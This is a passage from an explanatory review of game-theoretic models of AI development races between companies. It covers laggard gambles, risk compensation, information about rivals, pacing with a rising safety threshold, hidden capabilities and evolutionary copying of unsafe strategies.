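The next table shows how much the laggard's choice can matter. It uses the 14 and 11 percent figures from the example. The other inputs come from an illustration by Stafford and colleagues, in which partial deployment has a 1 percent disaster risk, full deployment of the stronger technology ends the race 25 percent of the time, and each developer has a 1 percent chance of learning more in each period. The disaster risks in the table follow from these inputs and the rules of the model.

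| Enmity | What the laggard does | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploys at once | 41% | 7% |

With enmity at 0.6, the gap is slightly safer than the tie, but the difference is too small to show after rounding. With enmity at 0.9, the gap is about six times as dangerous as the tie, because a laggard that catches up no longer needs to take a large risk to compete. At level 2 it has the same 14 percent chance of ending the race with a partial deployment, but that is now a 13 percent chance of victory and a 1 percent chance of disaster.

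The gamble harms the leader far more than it helps the laggard. At enmity 0.9, gambling instead of always waiting until it catches up raises the laggard's payoff from 0.12 to 0.16 and lowers the leader's from 0.91 to 0.49. In this example the leader continues to deploy partially, but with other numbers it may also hurry, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

### Why the laggard's threat becomes real

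In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the highest score always wins. A reckless laggard therefore limits how cautious the leader can be and still win, but it never causes a disaster itself.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a developer can win while it is behind, because its weaker technology may still succeed if the leader waits or fails. Unless the leader has completely mastered the technology, it therefore cannot rule out a gamble by the laggard, however cautiously or quickly it moves. The laggard's chance of winning from behind is also why the danger can fall when it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues give each developer a fixed capability and one choice, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a laggard that waits may later be able to compete more safely.

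Which model fits AI better depends on whether weaker technology can win a lasting advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the possibility of a decisive advantage as a key issue because worries about it could lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. An ordinary chatbot release does not end a race, so a company that releases a weaker product early is not making the gamble in this model. The model fits better if a lagging developer could use a system it barely understands to automate its own research and gain a lead its rivals could not reverse.

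Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on how a race ends. In their model, a laggard that waits keeps learning at no cost, so it holds back but stays in the race. They expect that if laggards could give up, effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where one side is about to quit. Liu's model partly supports this. The laggard gambles until it quits, and a leader with a moderately good gamble available also gambles shortly before that point.

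### More than two developers

The results of Stafford and colleagues also hold with more than two developers. With three, the safest arrangement depends on enmity and on how well the weaker technology works:

- If either is relatively low, one leader with two laggards is safest.
- If both are high, a three-way tie is safest.
- In between, two leaders with one laggard can be safer than either.

A race may become safer when one laggard catches up, even if another remains behind. This makes it harder to judge an industry's danger from the gap between its top two developers. The model's three levels are a simplification. Stafford and colleagues suggest that laggards may become more careful as the gap shrinks, even before they draw level.

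The main pattern holds when even level 3 technology remains dangerous. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if enmity is high and the weaker technology works well, but it is the safest of the three if enmity is low or the weaker technology works poorly. The pattern also holds when a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, because a laggard may still gamble to win the prize.

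### When safer technology leads to riskier use

Making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because developers may deploy a powerful version once it is somewhat safer instead of waiting or using a version they understand better. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the developers start at levels 2 and 1. If full deployment has a disaster risk above about 20 percent, neither deploys at first, and both deploy only partially if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys partially, and both would deploy fully in a tie. Below about 17 percent, both deploy fully from the start.

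Suppose safety research cuts the risk of full deployment from 21 to 16 percent. In the model, the probability that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even if the research cut the risk of full deployment to 5 percent, the lowest value in the example, the probability of disaster would still be about 5 percent, slightly higher than at the start.

This effect is strongest among developers that would otherwise have been careful. When enmity is high, developers are more likely to have already deployed their most dangerous technology, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues therefore do not oppose safety research, but they suggest that researchers sometimes work on a less powerful version of the technology first, to make it a more attractive substitute, or wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger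 substantially.

Their main example is autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. If the weapons become more reliable, governments may judge them safe enough to use even though substantial risks remain.

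## Is a race safer when developers know how far apart they are?

The examples so far assume that every developer knows every other developer's capability, but AI companies know less than that about their rivals. Better information lets a leader that is far ahead slow down safely, but it also shows close rivals how close they are. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. If developers do know their own capability, whether knowing their rivals' as well makes the race safer depends on enmity, how widely capabilities vary, and how much luck affects the outcome.

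### Three information conditions

Armstrong and colleagues keep the race described earlier, in which safety costs speed and the highest score wins, and change only what the developers know when they choose their safety levels:

- **Ignorance:** no developer knows any capability, even its own.
- **Private information:** each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'.
- **Public information:** every developer knows every capability.

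In all three conditions, developers know that each capability is a random number between 0 and µ. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where a developer does not know its own capability was close to the truth. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Their formulas give these average disaster risks for two developers:

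| | Ignorance | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases, but private and public information change places.

### Why ignorance is safest

In the first case, two ignorant developers each choose safety of 0.4. If one of them reduces its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 2.5 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.2 more to it than losing, so the better odds raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But it already had an even chance of winning, and its AI is now 1 percentage point less likely to work if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. Neither developer therefore has a reason to change. In general, two ignorant developers choose safety of µ/(2*e*), or complete safety if µ is at least 2*e*.

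Now suppose each developer learns its own capability. A weak developer learns that it will probably lose, and since its precautions matter only if it wins, it gives up little by dropping them. With two developers, each one's safety is its capability divided by 1 + *e*, capped at complete safety. A developer with a capability of 0.1 chooses safety of 0.07, and the strongest possible developer, with a capability of 0.4, chooses 0.27.

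Even the strongest developer is therefore less careful than an ignorant one. Weaker developers skip more precautions, which narrows the gaps between developers, so scores range only from 0 to 0.13 while capabilities range from 0 to 0.4. A change of 0.01 in safety changes a developer's chance of winning by up to 7.5 percentage points, three times as much as under ignorance.

Public information is dangerous because many races are close. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, and with µ at 0.4 the average lead is only 0.13, so the leader's average safety is 0.27. Without that information, two developers may be just as close, but neither knows that a small cut in safety would be enough to win.

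### Why private and public information change places

When µ and enmity are both low, as in the first case, private information is worse than public information. Under private information, no developer is strong enough to feel secure, so none chooses a safety level above 0.27. Under public information, a leader that is far ahead can choose a level as high as 0.8, and the leader's safety level exceeds 0.27 in 44 percent of races.

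In the second case, µ is 2 and strong developers are common. Under private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means its rival must be weak too. The winner's safety is below one half in 25 percent of races. Under public information, the winner's safety is below one half whenever its lead is less than 0.5, however strong both developers are. This happens in 44 percent of races.

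The difference in disaster risk between private and public information widens as µ rises. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the chance that both developers are weak falls with the square of µ, while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to µ. If µ doubles from 2 to 4 at enmity 1, the disaster risk falls from 33 to 8 percent under private information and from 42 to 23 percent under public information.

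When each developer knows only its own capability, adding competitors can also make the race safer. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the disaster risk is 3 percent with two developers and about 1 percent with five, because five developers are less likely than two to all be weak. If µ is low, adding developers still makes the race more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share information when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can prevent the trust developers need to reach agreements. Ignorance may be safest, but companies that can test their own models cannot realistically remain ignorant, so they can only choose whether to keep what they learn private or make it public.

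### How luck changes the comparison

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions in their version of the race, where luck also matters. Decisiveness, *m*, again sets how much a higher score improves the odds: a developer whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology is a refinement of an existing one.

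The next table shows how decisiveness affects two developers that know they are equal. The disaster risks follow from the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a score advantage of 0.1 | Disaster risk between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% |

If two developers learn that they are equally capable, this does no harm at a decisiveness of 2, because skipping precautions would hardly improve either one's odds of winning. But the harm grows quickly as decisiveness rises and luck matters less.

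Learning of a wide gap, by contrast, makes the race safer. At a decisiveness of 5, the disaster risk falls from 56 percent between equals to 10 percent when the leader is ahead by 1. The leader takes full precautions. The laggard chooses a safety level of 0.34, lower than the 0.44 it would choose if the two were equal, but it wins only 16 percent of the time.

Public information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on decisiveness. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. At these values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, give a risk of 49 percent in both conditions, so the difference between them comes from luck. The same formulas give a risk of only 20 percent under ignorance, and Emery-Xu and colleagues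 prove that ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

Luck makes public information safer relative to private information. Under public information, the leader gives up just enough safety to match the laggard's score. Tiny differences then decide the outcome, and luck quickly makes those differences less valuable, so both developers add precautions. Under private information, the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck hardly changes anyone's odds and developers add precautions more slowly. Luck also lets weak developers, which take the largest risks, win more often.

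Armstrong and colleagues found that the better choice depends on enmity and µ. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, even when both are fixed, it can also depend on how predictable the race is. They conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a technology's development and secrecy is safer near the end. This conclusion would be hard to apply to AI companies because nobody has measured the decisiveness of their race, although much of the companies' work refines an existing kind of model, which suggests that it is high.

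### What historical races show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical races. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned publicly that it was slightly behind. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then accelerated the American programme, which reached orbit four months later after a failed attempt. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to speed up.

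Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most laggards stay out of the race when the gap is wide and public, as it is between nuclear powers and most other countries. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to, while North Korea, where enmity was higher, built them.

The fourth case is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped that the United States would give up. The United States instead built missiles faster, because it believed it was behind and could not check how far. Its enmity towards the Soviet Union could also explain this.

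These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and acknowledge that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. The cases mostly show countries speeding up or holding back, and give little detail about which precautions anyone skipped.

### When a leader misjudges the gap

In all three conditions, developers may lack information, but their beliefs are correct on average. A developer can also misjudge its lead. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.4 but believes its lead is only 0.1. With enmity at 0.5, it would choose safety of 0.2 under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, although it could have won with 0.8. Its mistake raises the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 80 percent.

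The mistake is worse if the leader thinks it is the laggard. With enmity at 0.9, a developer that believes it is 0.3 behind plans for a safety level of only 0.03. This does no harm if it is behind, because its rival wins. But if it is 0.3 ahead, it wins with almost no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 97 percent instead of 67 percent.

Underestimating a rival can make this kind of race safer. Suppose enmity is again 0.5, and the leader is only 0.1 ahead but believes it is 0.4 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a laggard that knows the real gap overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader loses, but the disaster risk is about 30 percent, compared with 80 percent if the leader had known its real lead.

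Emery-Xu and colleagues use the wartime atomic bomb project as their example of a developer that raced because it did not know how far its rival had got. Fear of a German bomb was a key reason for the American and British programmes. Yet Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His armaments chief and physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany continued its research, and American investigators did not establish until November 1944 that it had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if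 he had known that Germany would fail.

The project also faced a possible disaster of the kind in these models. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that the team took this seriously and calculated that it would not happen, but wartime secrecy prevented outside review. Ord doubts that the team's own check was enough, because in 1954 American scientists made a serious error in a somewhat similar calculation, and a test bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

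The overestimate is a better explanation for why the project began than for why it continued. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and by then Japan had become the target. Correcting a mistaken belief may not stop a race once the developer has found another use for the technology.

The overestimate also does not show that the scientists acted unreasonably. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that they were right to push ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. Their clearer failure was not finding out more. Ord is surprised that the United States and Britain apparently spied very little on the German programme until late in the war, although they put great effort into sabotaging its supply of heavy water.

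The missile race involved a similar mistake. American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union might have several hundred long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, it found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40. *Are you really in a race?* describes several such overestimates, but also one underestimate. The United States expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union built one in four years. A few well-known mistakes cannot show whether rivals more often overestimate or underestimate each other.

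AI capabilities may be especially easy to misjudge. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that software is harder to verify than traditional military technology, and cites a warning by the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country could fake an advance and lead others to chase it. A misleading demonstration by an AI company could have the same effect on its rivals.

### Knowing when a rival has stopped

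Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, instead study how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. In their model, each of two firms advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. Progress by either firm can cause a disaster that ruins both, so the danger ends only when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms take long enough to find out, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival, unaware, kept adding to the danger.

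Faster detection does not always help. When firms are only moderately confident that their rivals are willing to stop at all, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. This can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only even faster detection restores it. In a related result, Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

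## Will a developer that is ahead stop and wait for safety work to catch up?

A leader may stop and wait if the danger is high enough and it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, because in their model a lead is useful only for winning, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it earns the leader money for as long as it lasts.

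### A moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can start again at any time. One unit of capability is the progress a firm makes in a year at full speed.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, more slowly than a racing firm's system improves. There is no danger while the better of the two firms' systems is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the yearly rate at which this happens, can be constant or grow with the distance above the threshold. During a pause, a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up with it.

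Each firm's profit increases at rate α with its own capability and decreases at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

### The pacing strategy

Fudenberg and Koh compare permanent racing with a pacing strategy, in which a firm's speed depends on its position:

- **A laggard** always races until it catches up.
- **A leader** races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the laggard catches up. If the threshold arrives first, the leader advances along it at speed *g* while the laggard keeps closing the gap.
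- **Two level firms** race if they are below the threshold and advance with it once they reach it. If they are slightly above it they pause, but if they are far above it they race.

This model assumes that danger depends only on the better system, so the laggard adds none by moving fast. Racing raises the laggard's profit and makes both firms slow down sooner. If the laggard held back, the leader would have less reason to wait for it. The assumption about danger is favorable to laggards. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard can cause a disaster with technology weaker than the leader's.

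### What slowing down costs

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They discount future profits at a rate of 0.06 a year, their profits grow at 0.04 a year if both race, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both pace, their profits grow at only 0.02 a year, but there is no danger. As a multiple of current yearly profit, each firm's future is then worth

1/(0.06 − 0.5 × 0.04) = 25.

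If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any time. A constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

1/(0.06 − 0.04 + hazard).

This comes to 25 at a hazard of 0.02 and 20 at a hazard of 0.03. The firms are indifferent at a hazard of 0.02 because each gives up profit growth of 0.02 when both halve their speed.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, which keeps net growth at 0.04. Halving its speed costs a firm 0.05 of yearly growth. If its rival does the same, the firm gets 0.03 back, because it loses less business to the rival's progress. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile at any hazard above 0.02, but slowing down alone requires a hazard above 0.05. These two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, divide races into three regions:

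| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 33.3 | Only racing |
| 0.03 | 25 | 20 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.06 | 25 | 12.5 | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

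### Three regions of danger

At a hazard of 0.01 a year, a firm can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 33.3 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat can keep it pacing forever. A disaster is certain eventually, but it takes a century on average, and the firms give little weight to profits that far ahead.

At 0.03, both firms would rather they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. A leader that is at the threshold and 2 units ahead of the laggard gets 20 from racing forever. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the laggard catches up four years later. The leader gets 22.4 if the laggard then paces too, but only 18.6 if the laggard keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the laggard to do.

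Some executives describe their position in similar terms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh recount that Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He thought he would, and Amodei agreed. In November, a group quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A firm in the middle region could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race. But a firm that only wanted its rivals to slow down could say the same things and race too, so this evidence can't settle which region the companies are in.

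At 0.06, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Firms may still not slow down if safety work starts too far behind.

The arrangement that earns the firms the most is also not always safe. When the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and α exceeds the discount rate plus the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. The example meets these conditions at a hazard of 0.03. Both firms then earn more than they would by pacing, but they do so by developing beyond the threshold.

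### Why a bigger lead delays the stop

With a constant hazard, the leader either waits immediately or never waits. At a hazard of 0.03, racing is worth 20 times the leader's current profit however far ahead it is, because the gap stays the same when both firms race. The value of waiting at the threshold falls from 25 for level firms to 22.4 with a lead of 2 and 18.9 with a lead of 6.

The laggard gains only half a unit a year on a pacing leader, so it needs 12 years to close a lead of 6. During that time the leader's profits shrink by about 1 percent a year, because the laggard's progress reduces them more than the leader's own slow progress raises them. The laggard slows down only when the firms are level, which lets both firms' profits grow again. The further ahead the leader is, the longer it must wait for this benefit.

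The next table follows from the equations of Fudenberg and Koh, again with a hazard of 0.03:

| Leader's distance above the threshold | Largest lead at which it will wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| More than 2.5 | It races even if the firms are level |

Waiting is less attractive above the threshold because the danger continues during the pause. If the firms stopped 2.5 units above it, safety work would need five years to catch up, and they would face the hazard throughout without making any progress. A leader that ignores safety for long enough therefore loses its reason to stop.

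When the hazard grows with distance, the leader may also race for a while and then pause. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a larger gap never makes it stop earlier. The leader's stopping point stays where it was, moves further above the threshold, or disappears because the leader now races forever. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is slightly above the upper cutoff, where permanent racing is not an equilibrium. A leader that is already above the threshold still goes further above it before pausing. The laggard then catches up, and both wait for safety work. When the effective hazard is above that cutoff, a leader exactly at the threshold instead paces, whatever the size of its lead.

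Real AI companies also earn money from being ahead, so waiting loses them money even if nobody overtakes them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Fudenberg and Koh account for this kind of loss, but the firms in their model care only about profit and would not accept it for the sake of a mission.

### Faster safety work and faster profits

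Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by matching it. If the threshold rises at 0.8 of full speed instead of half, the hazard cutoffs fall from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.008 and 0.02. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.03, and pacing becomes possible at 0.01, where the firms could only race before.

This works less well if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When safety work is fast, the hazard then grows only slowly for racing firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop. Patience helps in this case, because patient firms give more weight to the high hazards late in a long race.

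The profits from speed matter just as much. Suppose racing together raised both firms' profits at 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent, and the discount rate was even higher, as the model requires. Because the threshold rises half as fast as the profit growth rate, pacing would be worthwhile only if the hazard exceeded 20 percent a year. In a boom, companies could therefore have a selfish reason to accept dangers that most other people would not tolerate.

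### Hidden capabilities

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies can develop a system long before they deploy it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and deployment. A firm learns of its rival's new capability only at deployment, which is also when the capability starts to earn money and create danger.

Suppose each firm keeps to an agreed pace as long as its rival appears to, and races forever once it sees the rival go faster. A firm can cheat by racing internally while deploying systems it finished earlier, which still match the agreed pace. If systems are deployed a year after they are finished and the threshold rises at half of top speed, the cheater gains half a unit before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead. A longer lag before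 deployment allows a larger permanent lead, which increases the incentive to cheat.

The more the firms prefer pacing to open racing, the longer the lag at which pacing still holds. In the example with a hazard of 0.03, pacing is worth 25 and open racing 20, and pacing holds for any lag of up to about nine years. At a hazard of 0.021, open racing is worth 24.4, so even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile, and pacing fails if the lag is longer than about 10 months. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing holds for any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even when nobody notices.

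Firms can therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Amodei proposed giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November, as Amodei describes in the second essay. But evaluators at Anthropic can only reassure rivals about Anthropic, which still needs to know what those rivals are building. The rivals also won't learn anything in time unless the evaluators can share their findings before deployment.

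The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden system has no effect until the firm deploys it. Amodei writes that AI has been helping to build the next generation of AI, so a company that raced in secret could use its hidden system to go even faster. Hidden systems can also be dangerous before deployment, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### A laggard that does not fear the disaster

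The pacing strategy depends on the laggard slowing down once it catches up. A laggard that does not care about a disaster never slows down. The leader then faces the disadvantage of slowing down alone, so it does so only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, which is 0.05 in the example, instead of 0.02.

Even a leader willing to slow down will do so only while it is ahead. At a hazard of 0.06, a leader at the threshold with a lead of 2 does better by slowing down for the four years it takes the laggard to catch up, which delays the danger by that long. After that, the laggard will push the best system above the threshold whatever the former leader does. Slowing down would then reduce the former leader's profit without making anyone safer, so it races as well.

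A firm may also be unsure whether its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent. In one of their examples, a race would cause a disaster after a year on average, and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Their formulas give these results:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race until the disaster in every equilibrium.
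- Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria for firms that are willing to stop.
- Above about 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for them, because a firm gains by stopping first.

These percentages are low because the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of ending the race is worth a great deal. If the danger were smaller, firms would need more confidence in each other.

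A laggard might be reckless even if it has ordinary motives. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm always has future profits to lose, however far behind it is. But a company that expects to go bankrupt has little to lose from a disaster that ends everyone's profits, so it would be more like the desperate laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe.

### If winning is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh assume that no firm ever wins permanently. A leader can let its rival catch up, because it can always race again if the rival pulls ahead. If the first firm to reach some level of capability kept its advantage forever, the threat to race again would be useless once the rival had reached that level.

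Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race between firms to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Above a certain market size, the firms race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative. The University of Chicago points out that staying out would not protect a firm, because the harm is shared.

A finish line would also reverse the effect of the gap. A leader with a bigger lead could pause for longer and still finish first. But it would have to start racing again before the laggard caught up, so the two firms would never reach the point where both slow down.

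## What happens when unequal developers copy whatever strategy pays best?

The models so far assume that developers work out their best choice. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that they try different strategies and copy whoever does well. In the main evolutionary model of the AI race, copying spreads unsafe development in many conditions where all the developers would earn more if all were safe. That model gives every developer the same natural speed, and there appears to be no published evolutionary model of the AI race with unequal speeds. If its payoffs are extended to include a faster leader, a large lead makes safety secure, but a small lead can make the race more dangerous than no lead.

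### Copying instead of calculating

The theory comes from biology. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, dates it to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain contests between animals. Strategies that lead to more offspring become more common, even though animals don't reason about them. When researchers apply the theory to people or companies, strategies spread through copying instead of reproduction.

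A typical model starts with a population of players, each with a strategy. From time to time one player compares its payoff with that of another, picked at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other player earns, β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying, and e is again the mathematical constant. If β is 0, the choice is a coin toss. At a β of 0.1, a player that earns 10 less than the other copies it 73 percent of the time, and one that earns 60 less almost always does.

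Players also occasionally switch strategy at random. If these switches are rare, each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The model's main result is the long-run frequency of each strategy, which is the share of time the population spends with it.

AI companies may copy each other in this way when they don't know what works. *Both eyes open* (2023), which presents an evolutionary model of AI companies and their regulators, says both groups can be expected to explore and to imitate high performers. It notes that few companies can afford to work at the frontier, but that others compete in many applications of AI. Copying therefore describes how working habits spread through an industry better than it describes how a chief executive decides on one important release.

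### The baseline race

The Anh Han and three co-authors set out the standard evolutionary race in *To regulate or not*. Two developers compete for a prize, *B*. A safe developer takes *W* rounds to reach it and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. The faster developer takes the whole prize, and equally fast developers share it.

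An unsafe developer has a probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. The developers also share a modest income from their current products in each round, but an unsafe developer loses its share for that round if someone discovers it is unsafe.

Each developer in the population follows one of three strategies:

- **Always safe** takes precautions in every round.
- **Always unsafe** never does.
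- **Conditionally safe** takes precautions in the first round and then does whatever its rival did in the round before.

In the main example of a short race, a population of 100 developers competes in pairs for a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds. The prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a product income of 4 and a safety cost of 1, so almost everything depends on who wins. If the smaller amounts are left out and the prize is worth 1 per round, the average payoffs per round are:

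| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

The speed gain *s* raises the unsafe payoffs because a faster winner collects the same prize in fewer rounds. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival, even if that rival has a setback. A conditionally safe developer also loses to an unsafe rival in a short race, because it falls behind in the first round by playing safe and then only matches its rival's speed.

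### Three zones

When everyone is safe, each developer earns 0.5. When everyone is unsafe, each earns (1 − *p*)*s*/2. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But the strategy that is better for the group may not be the one that spreads. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more when the population is evenly divided between the two. Safe developers then average 0.25, because they earn 0.5 in half of their races and nothing in the rest. Unsafe developers average 0.75(1 − *p*)*s*. Safety earns more when

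*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide short races into three zones:

- **Setback probability above 0.78:** safety is better for the group, and it spreads.
- **Between 0.33 and 0.78:** safety is better for the group, but unsafe development spreads.
- **Below 0.33:** unsafe development is better for the group, and it spreads.

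At a setback probability of 0.6, for example, each developer earns 0.5 if all are safe and 0.3 if all are unsafe. But when the population is evenly divided, unsafe developers earn 0.45 and safe ones 0.25, so developers copy the unsafe ones until everyone is worse off than if all were safe.

Up to a setback probability of 0.67, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer whose rival is safe does better by being safe too, so mutual safety is an equilibrium. Copying the most profitable strategy still leads developers away from it, because a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one.

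A larger speed gain raises both boundaries. If cutting corners triples a developer's speed, the middle zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89. Unsafe development then spreads in more conditions, but in the model it is also good for the group in more conditions.

That judgement compares only the developers' own earnings. At a setback probability of 0.3, an entirely unsafe population earns 0.525 per developer, compared with 0.5 for an entirely safe one, so unsafe development counts as the better outcome despite the 30 percent chance of a setback. *To regulate or not* calls the lowest zone the innovation zone and advises against regulating it. The advice holds only if setbacks do little harm to anyone else. In a version of the model in the supplement, a setback also destroys a safe rival's earnings. The boundaries stay the same in short races, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival earned almost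 nothing anyway. Neither version includes customers or bystanders.

In this race, some developers are faster than others only because they cut corners on safety. Two safe developers always finish together, as do two unsafe ones. No developer starts with more talent, money or computing power, so the zones cannot show what a leader with a natural advantage would do.

### Few developers, many rivals

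The upper boundary of 0.78 also assumes a large population, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, quote a general condition for which of two strategies is more common in a population of any size. With the baseline payoffs, the condition gives an upper boundary of 0.85 for five developers and 0.90 for three. With only two developers, copying favours unsafe development no matter how likely a setback is.

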